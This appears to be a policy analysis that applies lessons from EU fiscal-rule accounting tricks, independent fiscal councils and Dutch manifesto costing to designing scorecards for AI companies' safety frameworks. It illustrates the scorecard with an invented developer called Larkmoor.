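Countries that use the euro are supposed to keep their annual deficits below 3% of GDP and their debts below 60%. The deficit limit got most of the political attention, so governments had a reason to leave spending out of the deficit figure even if they still had to borrow for it. In 2002 Eurostat, the EU's statistical agency, challenged Portugal over about €7.4 billion of subsidies to seven public companies, including the Lisbon metro. Portugal had recorded the subsidies as purchases of shares, which don't count towards the deficit.

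Such tricks leave a trace because the borrowing still adds to the debt. If a government reports a deficit of €6 billion but its debt rises by €10 billion, the €4 billion difference is called a *stock-flow adjustment*. Some adjustments have legitimate causes. Finland's debt in 2003 was 64 percentage points of GDP higher than its past budgets implied, but Finland had been investing its surpluses instead of repaying debt. Researchers therefore look for adjustments that grow when a government has a reason to hide a deficit.

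von Hagen and Wolff (2006), in *What do deficits tell us about debt?*, compared 15 EU countries before and after the deficit rules took full effect in 1998. From 1980 to 1997 the correlation between deficits and stock-flow adjustments was −0.03, so the two were practically unrelated. From 1998 to 2003 it was −0.53, which means that larger adjustments tended to go with smaller reported deficits. In their main estimate for the later period, each extra euro of adjustment went with a reported deficit about 25 cents lower. The link was strongest for the part of the deficit that rises and falls with the economy, which is painful to cut in a recession.

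A comparison of two periods can't rule out the effects of other changes around 1998. The pattern held, though, when the researchers left out countries with unusual figures, such as Greece and Finland. They also found that the average adjustment grew by 0.80 points of GDP in countries whose debt was rising by more than 3% of GDP a year, and by only 0.44 points in the others. But a large adjustment itself raises the debt and so helps put a country in the first group, which makes that comparison less convincing.

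In *It Isn't Just about Greece*, Alt, Lassen and Wehner (2014) asked which governments used these tricks most. They studied 14 EU countries from 1990 to 2007 and scored each country on budget transparency, including whether it published reliable, independently audited accounts.

| Estimated effect on stock-flow adjustments | At Greece's level of transparency | At Italy's and Portugal's level | In the most transparent countries |
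|---|---|---|---|
| Each year closer to an election | +1% of GDP | +0.5% of GDP | No clear effect |
| Introduction of the EU's deficit rules | +4% of GDP | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Alt and colleagues estimate that Portugal's adjustment in 2002, an election year, would have been €1.5 billion smaller if the election had been two years away. Governments with opaque budgets also used adjustments more in economic slumps. The finding about elections is fairly persuasive, because it is hard to see why innocent adjustments would follow the electoral calendar only in countries with opaque budgets. But the study measures transparency only once for each country, so the score may partly reflect some other lasting trait of the country, such as a more professional civil service.

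The EU's reformed fiscal rules include the projected stock-flow adjustment in the calculation of the spending path each government must follow. AI graders could similarly check a company's claims against a record that is harder to adjust, for example by comparing the traffic the company says its monitors covered with the traffic it billed for.

### Forecasts that promised to meet the limit

A government can also meet a deficit limit on paper by predicting that next year's deficit will be small. *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013) compared official forecasts with results in 17 European countries. On average, the forecasts were too optimistic by 0.5% of GDP one year ahead, 1.3% two years ahead and 2.4% three years ahead. Before the financial crisis, euro countries made only one two-year-ahead forecast that breached the 3% limit,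 although actual breaches were common.

The most informative comparison is between countries whose deficits were already over 3% of GDP. Only those in the euro risked sanctions or embarrassment for exceeding the limit, and their budget forecasts for the following year were more over-optimistic than the other countries' by about 1.7 points of GDP. Both groups had large deficits to explain, so the difference suggests that the 3% rule was a cause. However, euro countries also differed in other ways, and the financial crisis hit some of them especially hard.

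Among euro countries over the 3% limit, government budget forecasts were less biased where an independent body published its own. The bias was 2.7 points smaller one year ahead and 2.8 points smaller two years ahead, differences nearly as large as the limit itself. No EU country legally required its government to use the independent forecast, so if the effect is real, publishing a competing forecast may have been enough to reduce the bias.

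Frankel and Schreger warn that countries that care about honest forecasts may be more likely to create independent forecasters. In their two-year result, governments outside the euro with deficits over 3% and an independent forecaster were over 4 points *more* optimistic than those without one, and the researchers can't explain why. This part of the study covers 15 countries, with only a few in each of these groups, so the direction of the main finding deserves more trust than its size.

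A second paper, *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013), found that official forecasts in 31 countries were generally more over-optimistic than private-sector forecasts. A large gap between the two was also a warning sign before anyone knew the result. A grader could collect outside forecasts of when a model will reach a dangerous capability and publish them beside the company's own. A company that always predicted much later dates than everyone else would need to explain why, even though it might know its models better.

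### Did fiscal councils cause the improvement?

*Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018) compares the record of each of 27 EU countries with and without a council, allowing for shocks that hit every country in the same year. Its main estimates are modest and uncertain.

| Outcome | Estimated difference with a council | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism in growth forecasts | 0.3 points lower | Could easily be chance |
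| Optimism in budget forecasts | 0.7 points of GDP lower | Could easily be chance |
| Size of errors in budget forecasts, in either direction | 1.1 points of GDP smaller | Weak |
| Compliance with deficit and spending rules | 1.1 points of GDP better | Weak in the main estimate, stronger in some others |

"Weak" here means that if councils had no effect, a difference this large would still occur by chance between 5% and 10% of the time. The estimated fall in budget errors is about two thirds of the average error, so it would be important if it were real. Councils would also plausibly matter more for budgets than for growth, because banks and international bodies publish many growth forecasts, but few others forecast the government's revenue and spending.

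Comparing a country with its own past removes the effect of differences that never change, such as a long tradition of thrift, but not of changes that happen when the council arrives. Suppose a new finance minister starts publishing honest forecasts and also sets up a council. A researcher could credit the council with an improvement that the minister would have made anyway. To help separate the two explanations, Beetsma and colleagues looked for something that affects whether a country has a council but has no other effect on its budget. They found nothing suitable.

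EU law offers a possible way round the problem. From 2011 it required member states to have independent bodies monitor their fiscal rules, so some governments set up councils they might not have chosen. If those councils had worked as well as the ones governments created voluntarily, it would have been harder to argue that only well-behaved governments create councils. The researchers tried this comparison but had too few cases to learn much. They also couldn't tell which features of a council, such as legal independence or a protected budget, made a difference.

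A reluctant government might also create a council that can't do much. A VoxEU column describes an index for judging, from a council's design, including how broad its mandate is, whether its founders wanted a smokescreen or a real source of information.

The studies disagree about the effect of fiscal rules themselves. Beetsma and colleagues found that stricter rules went with more optimistic budget forecasts. Frankel and Schreger found that strong national deficit rules made forecasts less optimistic in euro countries whose deficits exceeded 3% of GDP. The two studies covered different countries and years and measured strictness differently, so they could both be right. The first finding is a reason to worry about strict AI safety thresholds that a company tests by itself.

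None of this work directly tests whether councils reduce accounting tricks. Beetsma and colleagues warn that pressure from councils could encourage "creative accounting practices" that are too sophisticated for their data to capture. Forecasts and compliance could therefore improve while governments hid problems through accounting tricks that the data miss.

### Dutch parties that ask for a score

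Unlike European governments, which had no choice about the deficit limit, AI companies choose whether to publish most of their promises. Dutch parties also choose whether to ask CPB, the national forecasting bureau, to cost their manifestos. The three largest parties first did so in 1986, and any party in parliament can now take part.

CPB scores a list of measures that each party submits, which is much more detailed than the manifesto voters read. Its analysts question the party until they know what to calculate. To score a promise to "make the tax system fairer", for example, they need the new tax rate, the income at which it applies and a starting date. CPB measures all the parties against the same baseline and publishes their results together a few weeks before the vote, so a party can't pick its own baseline or release only its flattering results.

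CPB is also sceptical of promises that are easier to write than to carry out. It won't credit a party with savings from cutting waste unless the party says what the government would do differently. It can reject a measure that the Netherlands could not legally introduce in the next term. It leaves some benefits uncounted when research can't support an estimate, and parties that want to spend more on schools or science have often found this unfair.

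Parties see provisional results and can change their lists before publication. This helps them correct mistakes, but it also lets them search for measures that do well in CPB's models. A party that wants to show higher employment, for example, has a reason to choose the tax credits and benefit cuts that the models associate with more people in work. Dutch politicians and economists have complained for decades about manifestos written for the model. The evidence is mostly their testimony and the obvious incentive, because nobody can compare the manifestos with the ones the same parties would have written without CPB's scoring.

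Some tailoring of plans to the model is desirable. If a party discovers that its plan costs €5 billion more than it thought and finds the money, the exercise has worked. Tailoring becomes a problem when a party adds a measure it doesn't believe in because it scores well in the model, or drops a good one because the model doesn't capture its benefit. A grader of AI safety frameworks would also find it hard to tell whether a company had learned from its grade or had learned to write for the grader.

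The other weakness is that parties can refuse to take part. In 2023 the two parties that gained the most seats, Geert Wilders's PVV and Pieter Omtzigt's New Social Contract, had both stayed out of the costing. Omtzigt was a prominent critic of politicians' reliance on models. Before the October 2025 election, D66, the VVD, the Christian Democrats and the GreenLeft–Labour alliance were among the parties that took part, but the PVV again did not. It won 26 seats, the same number as D66. These results show that a party can refuse and still come first, but they don't prove that refusing loses no votes, because voters had many other things on their minds.

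In Australia, by contrast, a large party can't stay out of the post-election report by refusing to submit its policies. The Parliamentary Budget Office, created in 2012, costs policies for members of parliament on request and keeps those requests confidential outside the election period. After each election, it must publish a report on the main parties' commitments, including promises they never submitted for costing.

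But the report appears after people have voted, and parties still decide when to release their own figures during the campaign. Before the 3 May 2025 election, Labor published its costings on 28 April and the opposition Coalition on 1 May, by which time millions of Australians had already voted early. An AI grader could combine the strengths of each system by grading every large developer, whether or not it cooperates, and publishing all the results on one date before the next major releases. However, the Australian office can work out the cost of a promise from public statements and official data, while much of the evidence about an AI company stays inside the company.

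### Which AI companies' grades have risen?

The Future of Life Institute has now published four editions of its AI Safety Index, which is enough to look for trends.

| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | F | D | D− |
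| xAI | D− | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D− | D− |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |

The four large American developers at the top all have better grades than in 2024, though most of the improvement came in the first year. Between the last two editions, only Meta's grade rose, while OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek got lower grades. OpenAI's drop may mean very little, because it narrowly missed keeping its C+.

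Some of the movement in grades comes from changes in the index. It had 33 indicators in summer 2025, 35 that winter and 37 in 2026. The two newest cover serious incidents and military use of AI, so a company could lose marks in 2026 for something the index had not previously examined in the same way. The Future of Life Institute also added a reviewer. Z.ai went from D to F and back to D within a year, and its conduct is unlikely to have changed that much.

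The survey may have affected the two biggest changes in rank. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five companies had answered the institute's questions for the winter edition. Five answered again in 2026, but xAI had dropped out and Meta had joined. xAI then fell from fourth place to seventh, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. The survey explains at most part of these changes, because Meta had also published a more detailed framework and reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. A grader could measure the survey's influence by asking reviewers to grade each company twice, first without the survey answers and then with them.

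Some grades do respond to events. Cumming reports that scores for current harms fell considerably in the winter edition, largely because of incidents in which ChatGPT users came to serious harm. Grading on such incidents is closer to measuring conduct than grading a new policy document is, but the grade changes only after the harm has occurred.

SaferAI's total scores are steadier than its marks for individual parts of a framework. It gave xAI 18% in July 2025 and 16% in its later study, after xAI had replaced firm wording with "may". Over the same period, its mark for Meta's risk modelling dropped by 28 points, although Meta made no major revision to its framework. If regrading much the same text can move one mark that far, readers can't tell from a two-point fall in a total whether a company has got worse. SaferAI could solve this by having the same researchers mark the old and new versions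 side by side, without knowing which is which.

### Have grades changed what companies do?

Stelling and colleagues argue, plausibly, that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. But no frontier developer is known to have said that it changed a safety policy because of a grade, and when a policy improves after a bad grade, the cause may be a new law, a new model or a competitor.

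The best documented response concerns disclosure. In October 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities published the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which checks whether AI developers disclose 100 kinds of information, such as where their training data came from. Developers scored an average of 37 out of 100. For the second edition, in May 2024, the researchers asked developers to report on themselves, and the average rose to 58. On average, each developer released about 17 kinds of information that it had not previously made public.

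This is much better evidence than a rising grade, because the researchers could identify the new information and knew that the companies had released it as part of the exercise. But the average fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition, partly because the index used tougher criteria and a different mix of companies, and partly because companies disclosed less. Disclosure is also one of the least demanding things a grader can ask for. Telling the public how a company trained its model doesn't make the model safer, although it may help someone else find a problem.

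A company's conduct can differ greatly from what its safety framework says. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 50% for the tone set by its leaders, partly because its framework says that xAI "seriously considers safety and security". Less than a year later, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no sign of continuing work at xAI on the most extreme risks. The two judgements cover different dates and questions, and both may be correct. But a reader who saw only the first would get the wrong impression of the company.

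Companies at the top of the index have also become less willing to bind themselves. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally when they approach a danger threshold. By 2026, all four had also dropped bans on military uses of their models. Grading evidently didn't prevent these decisions. It may have slowed them or made them more embarrassing, but nobody can observe how the companies would have behaved without it.

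Graders could learn more from an experiment that randomizes criteria, since there are too few frontier developers to randomize companies. SaferAI could mark companies on all 65 of its criteria, then publish the marks for a random half immediately and the rest a year later. If companies improved more on the published half, publicity would be the likely reason. Companies might guess the unpublished marks from SaferAI's earlier work, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. The experiment would also measure only whether grades improve documents, so someone would have to test the safeguards to learn whether grades improve conduct.

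### How well have companies kept their pledges?

AI companies' record on two sets of voluntary commitments gives a grader some idea of how much to trust the next set. In 2023 the White House persuaded leading companies to make eight commitments, including outside testing of their models and protection of the model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. Sixteen companies eventually signed. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani examined what the companies had publicly disclosed about each commitment.

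OpenAI scored highest of the 16 companies, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means only that a company published no evidence that it kept the promise, which may reflect caution or neglect. A company could let a trusted auditor confirm the protection without publishing the details.

The main pledge from the Seoul summit of 2024 was easier to check, because companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. Twelve of the 20 signatories had one by the end of 2025, but that total overstates the pledge's effect because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit began. Of the other 17, nine produced a framework. xAI released only a draft by the deadline and took six months to publish the final version, after saying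 it would do so within three.

Mistral and Z.ai, which signed in Seoul but still have no framework, have faced no formal penalty under the pledge. Cohere published a framework, which scored 8% in SaferAI's study. A grader who checked only for publication would have to mark Cohere's promise as kept. But the Seoul text also asked companies to set out thresholds for intolerable risk and explain what they would do if a model reached them, and on those points a framework that scores 8% is hardly more than a start.

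## What would an AI safety scorecard built on budget rules look like?

Larkmoor is an AI developer invented to illustrate the scorecard. Its safety framework makes five commitments, which count equally. The marks follow the steps of SaferAI's percentage scale. The face-value column shows the marks for the text as written, and the other two columns show the marks under budget rules on 1 December 2026.

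| Commitment | Face value | In force today | Dated promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security controls, already in force | 90 | 90 | – |
| Outside review, due 1 September 2027 | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Safeguards "to be developed" | 50 | 0 | – |
| A pause Larkmoor "may consider" if risk is "severe" | 50 | 10 | – |
| A danger threshold set relative to rivals | 75 | 25 | – |
| Average over all five | 68 | 25 | 15 |

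Larkmoor scores 68 at face value but only 25 for what is in force. The outside review accounts for 15 points of the gap, and the card shows those points separately because Larkmoor may still earn them. The other 28 points come from safeguards that nobody has designed (10), the optional pause (8) and the threshold that moves with competitors (10).

### The reasons for each mark

Larkmoor keeps its 90 for security because an outside firm tested the controls in October and confirmed that two people must approve any access to the model weights. If Larkmoor's word were the only evidence, the mark would be zero until somebody checked. It would also be lower if the testers had examined only some of the computers that hold the weights. Comparable evidence exists for real filters against misuse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the research group FAR.AI attacked four leading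 models under identical conditions and broke two for under $300 each, while the other two withstood the attacks.

The outside review earns nothing today because no reviewer has started work. Once the review is finished, the grader should score what the reviewers did, which could be worth more or less than the promised 75. That score depends largely on whether the reviewers can publish without Larkmoor's approval. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies they studied had promised to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.

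Larkmoor's undeveloped safeguards have no design or deadline, so they get no credit in either column. With a deadline and a test of success, they would count as dated commitments, but they would get credit for being in force only once they were working.

The optional pause earns nothing by itself, because two readers couldn't agree on when Larkmoor had broken it. The 10 is for the framework's next sentence, which names an officer who can stop a training run. Company records show this officer has the necessary access. To earn more, Larkmoor would have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. The Future of Life Institute points out that two real companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development in 2026 but left all three points undefined.

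Another grader might follow CBO's usual practice for very uncertain actions and count the pause at half its face value. That would raise the pause's mark to 25 and the in-force average to 28. Giving the pause no credit would lower the average to 23, so the choice makes little difference to the average.

Larkmoor considers a model dangerous only if it is clearly more capable than competitors' models. It scores 25 for this threshold because it runs the tests and publishes the results, so outsiders can make their own comparison with a fixed date. A fixed limit would restore most of the lost marks. If Larkmoor stopped publishing the results, the score would drop to zero.

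### Fitting it on one page

CBO's 2024 estimate for the bill on voluntary AI guidelines is a good model for the scorecard's layout. It fits on one page, and its table has separate lines for different kinds of spending and columns for one, five and ten years. One cell is marked "not estimated", meaning that CBO did not work out a figure, whereas a zero would mean that it expected no effect. The page also has yes-or-no answers to questions about later decades and names the analyst and the reviewer.

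Larkmoor's card could carry the same kind of information beneath its marks.

| Line on the card | Larkmoor's entry |
|---|---|
| Document graded | Safety framework, version 1 |
| In force | 25 |
| Dated promises | 15, due 1 September 2027 |
| Promises without a date or a clear meaning | Two, with the company's explanations |
| Can the company weaken its standard if rivals weaken theirs? | Yes |
| Delivery record | No promise has fallen due |
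| Evidence | Outside security test; company records; published test results |
| Graders | Two named readers and a named reviewer |

The grader should also publish the individual marks, because the average depends on the weights. Doubling the weight of the security controls raises the face-value score to about 72 and the in-force score to about 36.

| Commitment with double weight | Face value | In force |
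|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 25 |
| Security controls | 72 | 36 |
| Outside review | 69 | 21 |
| Safeguards "to be developed" | 65 | 21 |
| Optional pause | 65 | 23 |
| Threshold relative to rivals | 69 | 25 |

The in-force score changes more because most of it comes from one strong mark. It stays far below the face-value score under all six weightings, so the finding that Larkmoor has promised much more than it has put in place doesn't depend on the weights.

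Rankings are less reliable. Suppose a second firm scores 50 for security, 75 for a completed outside review, and zero on everything else. Its average is 25, the same as Larkmoor's. Doubling the weight of security puts Larkmoor ahead by 36 to 29, while doubling the weight of the review puts the other firm ahead by 33 to 21. A grader using equal weights should call this a tie and let readers choose the weights that suit their purpose.

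### Where the rules could come from

An AI safety scorecard could borrow many of its rules from budget scorekeepers. *Scorekeeping Guidelines* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), contains sixteen rules that OMB shares with CBO and the two congressional budget committees. Seven of them have useful counterparts in grading AI safety commitments.

| Federal guideline | Rule for the AI scorecard |
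|---|---|
| Money approved now for a later year counts in the later year | A promise counts when the company delivers it |
| Postponing money that is already available counts as cancelling it now and granting it again later | Postponing a working safeguard counts as withdrawing it and making a new promise |
| A condition that Congress controls, short of passing a law, is not an event to score | A company's own finding that risk is "severe" can't support credit for a promise |
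| If officials may move money between accounts, scorekeepers assume they will unless evidence suggests otherwise | If a company may weaken a safeguard, the grader assumes it will unless evidence suggests otherwise |
| Relabelling spending after a budget agreement doesn't change how it counts under that agreement | Renaming a safeguard earns nothing |
| A saving that appears in two bills counts once | A promise that appears in two documents counts once |
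| Money for administrators produces no scored savings | Forming a safety team earns no credit for what the team might achieve |

The budget guidelines deal mainly with costs, so a rule copied from them can have the opposite effect when it is applied to benefits. For example, counting money only when it becomes available lets Congress keep a later cost out of this year's total. The same timing rule keeps a benefit that Larkmoor hasn't yet delivered out of its score.

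Under the guideline on moving money, scorekeepers count "may" as "will". This is a sensible way to read permission to remove a protection, though it is too generous for a promise to provide one. Stelling and colleagues note that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework introduced such a permission, which allowed the company to justify a release on the ground that the model added only marginally to the risk from competitors' models. A company that had repeatedly declined to use such a permission could offer that record as evidence against reading its "may" as "will".

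The federal guidelines change only if every scorekeeper agrees, which seldom happens, according to Budget Counsel. This makes it hard to change them to suit one bill, but it would be too rigid for AI, where new kinds of safeguard appear every year. An AI grader could revise its rules on a fixed date each year and publish one round of scores under both the old and new rules. It should also keep all its rules in one document, whereas the rules behind a CBO estimate come from several statutes, the procedures of both chambers, precedent and a 1967 presidential commission report, according to CBO.

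None of this covers who is qualified to grade or how to report a fault. The Government Accountability Office's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), a manual for auditors of public programmes, covers professional qualifications, quality control and audit reports. American government auditors usually build a finding from four elements: the standard that applied, what they found, the cause and the effect. If Larkmoor missed its outside review, the entry might read: "The framework required a review by 1 September 2027. None had begun. The company had not budgeted for one. Nobody outside the company has checked its risk estimates."

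### Larkmoor rewrites its framework

In March 2027, Larkmoor publishes a longer and more polished version 2. It describes the outside reviewers' qualifications in detail but moves their deadline to 1 June 2028. It renames the undeveloped safeguards the "Adaptive Protection Programme" and lists six areas of research. An appendix exempts research staff until 2028 from the two-person rule for access to model weights.

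A grader who takes the text at face value raises the review from 75 to 90 and the renamed safeguards from 50 to 75, and may miss the exemption. The result depends on which text the grader uses.

| Method | Version 1 | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Face value | 68 | 76 |
| In force, judged by the new text | 25 | 25 |
| In force, judged by the old text | 25 | 17 |

Larkmoor's security controls keep their score of 90 under the framework's new text because they still do what it promises. They drop to 50 under the old text because many of the people with access no longer need a second person's approval. The grader follows the guideline on postponement and records the exemption as a safeguard withdrawn now, with a new promise to restore it in 2028. The grader gives no credit for renaming the research programme, and keeps the outside review on the dated list with both deadlines, counted as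 postponed once.

Larkmoor may have had a good reason for the exemption, for example if the two-person rule delayed urgent security repairs. The change log should include Larkmoor's explanation and any evidence for it, so readers can decide whether it justifies the eight-point fall.

xAI's framework shows why the old text matters outside an invented example. Stelling and colleagues report that a draft contained specific capability thresholds and that xAI removed them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests. Someone who read only the final version would have found no threshold for Grok 4 to cross. xAI could fairly reply that a draft wasn't binding, so a grader should label the comparison accordingly.

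The grader, not the company, must also keep the delivery record. OMB's *Overview of Scoring Legislation* (2023) describes running totals with a similar purpose, but Congress can clear them by passing a law. Larkmoor shouldn't be able to clear its record by publishing version 3.

### Ways to game the new rules

Once dated promises have their own column, Larkmoor has a reason to make many easy ones. Suppose it adds ten, such as publishing a blog post and holding a workshop, and keeps them all but misses the outside review. It can advertise that it kept 10 of its 11 promises, or 91%. To prevent this, the grader should assign points before the deadlines, according to how much protection each promise would provide. If the ten easy promises are worth 5 points in total and the review is worth 15, Larkmoor earns 5 of 20 points, or 25%.

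The safety accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 would make a good first test of such a scorecard. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the accord contained promises but no dates and carries no penalties. On 3 December the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

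The scorecard would have given the accord no points in September. Since 3 December its promises have belonged on the dated list. Hiring an auditor will fulfil one of them, and the grader should then record that promise as kept but wait for the first audit before giving credit for protection. *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, notes that the accord does not specify which "key areas" the companies' new controls must monitor. Two companies could therefore both meet the deadline with controls of very different scope.

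Larkmoor could also write a threshold that is precise but too narrow. Suppose it promises to pause if a model completes all 40 steps of a simulated cyberattack without help. Two readers would always agree on the result, but a model that completed 39 steps would be nearly as dangerous and wouldn't trigger the pause. Similarly, Stelling and colleagues found that Meta's framework starts its process for adding new risks only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from end to end, which could miss dangerous abilities below that level.

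Budget rules with a numerical limit give agencies a strong reason to stay just under it. Suppose a federal agency wants to lease a building worth $100 million. Under OMB's guidelines, if the present value of the lease payments is more than $90 million, scorekeepers count the full amount at the start. If it is $89 million and the lease has a cancellation clause and passes several other tests, they count only the first year's payments and the cost of cancelling. The guidelines make the limit harder to exploit by adding tests that involve no numbers, such as whether the building suits general use and whether a private market for it exists.

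A grader could combine numbers and judgement in the same way. It could keep the 40-step test but also ask whether the threshold would have caught models that Larkmoor or its competitors later decided to restrict. A threshold that would have missed them all deserves a low mark, however precise it is. This check works only for familiar dangers, because there are no earlier models on which to test a threshold for a new danger.

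Finally, Larkmoor could refuse to take part. If the grader averaged only the commitments it could check, Larkmoor could score 90 by submitting evidence for its best one and withholding the rest. The card should instead score unverified claims as zero and show how much they might add. If Larkmoor withheld its security evidence, it would score 7, with a note that the score would be 25 if its claims were true. A company with good controls loses more by refusing than one with poor controls, so readers have some reason to suspect a company that refuses, though some companies will have real secrets to protect.

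A low score may not persuade a company that has decided to ignore the grader, just as some Dutch parties have stayed out of the official costing. Governments have more power to obtain the evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval before a developer could release an advanced model. It would rely on independent verification organisations (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). If it became law, a company that refused to cooperate could miss its release date.

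### Does the scorecard punish honesty?

Larkmoor could complain that it admitted it had no safeguards for some future risks and got the same zero as a company that had never considered them, and that announcing a review nine months early earned it nothing today. The complaint is partly right. Admitting the unsolved problem didn't raise Larkmoor's score, but its openness hasn't put it behind a silent rival, which would score 18 with the same security controls and no other commitments.

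The best remedy is to reward what a company does while it looks for an answer. Larkmoor could promise not to release a more capable model until outside experts had approved safeguards for it. That rule would take effect immediately, and an outsider could check it. If the grader gave it 50, Larkmoor's in-force score would rise from 25 to 35 without any credit for safeguards that don't exist. Larkmoor would also have to delay the release until the safeguards were approved, which a promise to do more research doesn't require.

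Graders should treat companies that admit lapses differently. If Larkmoor discovers that its two-person rule failed for a month, the grader can base the security mark on how the failure became known.

| What happened | Security mark |
|---|---|
| No known lapse | 90 |
| Larkmoor found, fixed and reported it | 75 |
| An outsider found it and Larkmoor hadn't known | 50 |
| An outsider found it and Larkmoor had hidden it | 25 |

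Larkmoor loses 15 points if it reports the lapse, and 65 if it hides the lapse and somebody finds out. A company that cared only about its score would report the lapse if it thought the chance of discovery was above about 23%. At a 10% chance, it would lose only 6.5 points on average by hiding the lapse, so the grader would need more outside testing or a larger penalty for concealment. Removing the 15-point deduction would make reporting more attractive, but a company whose controls failed every month could then keep its score of 90 by reporting each failure.
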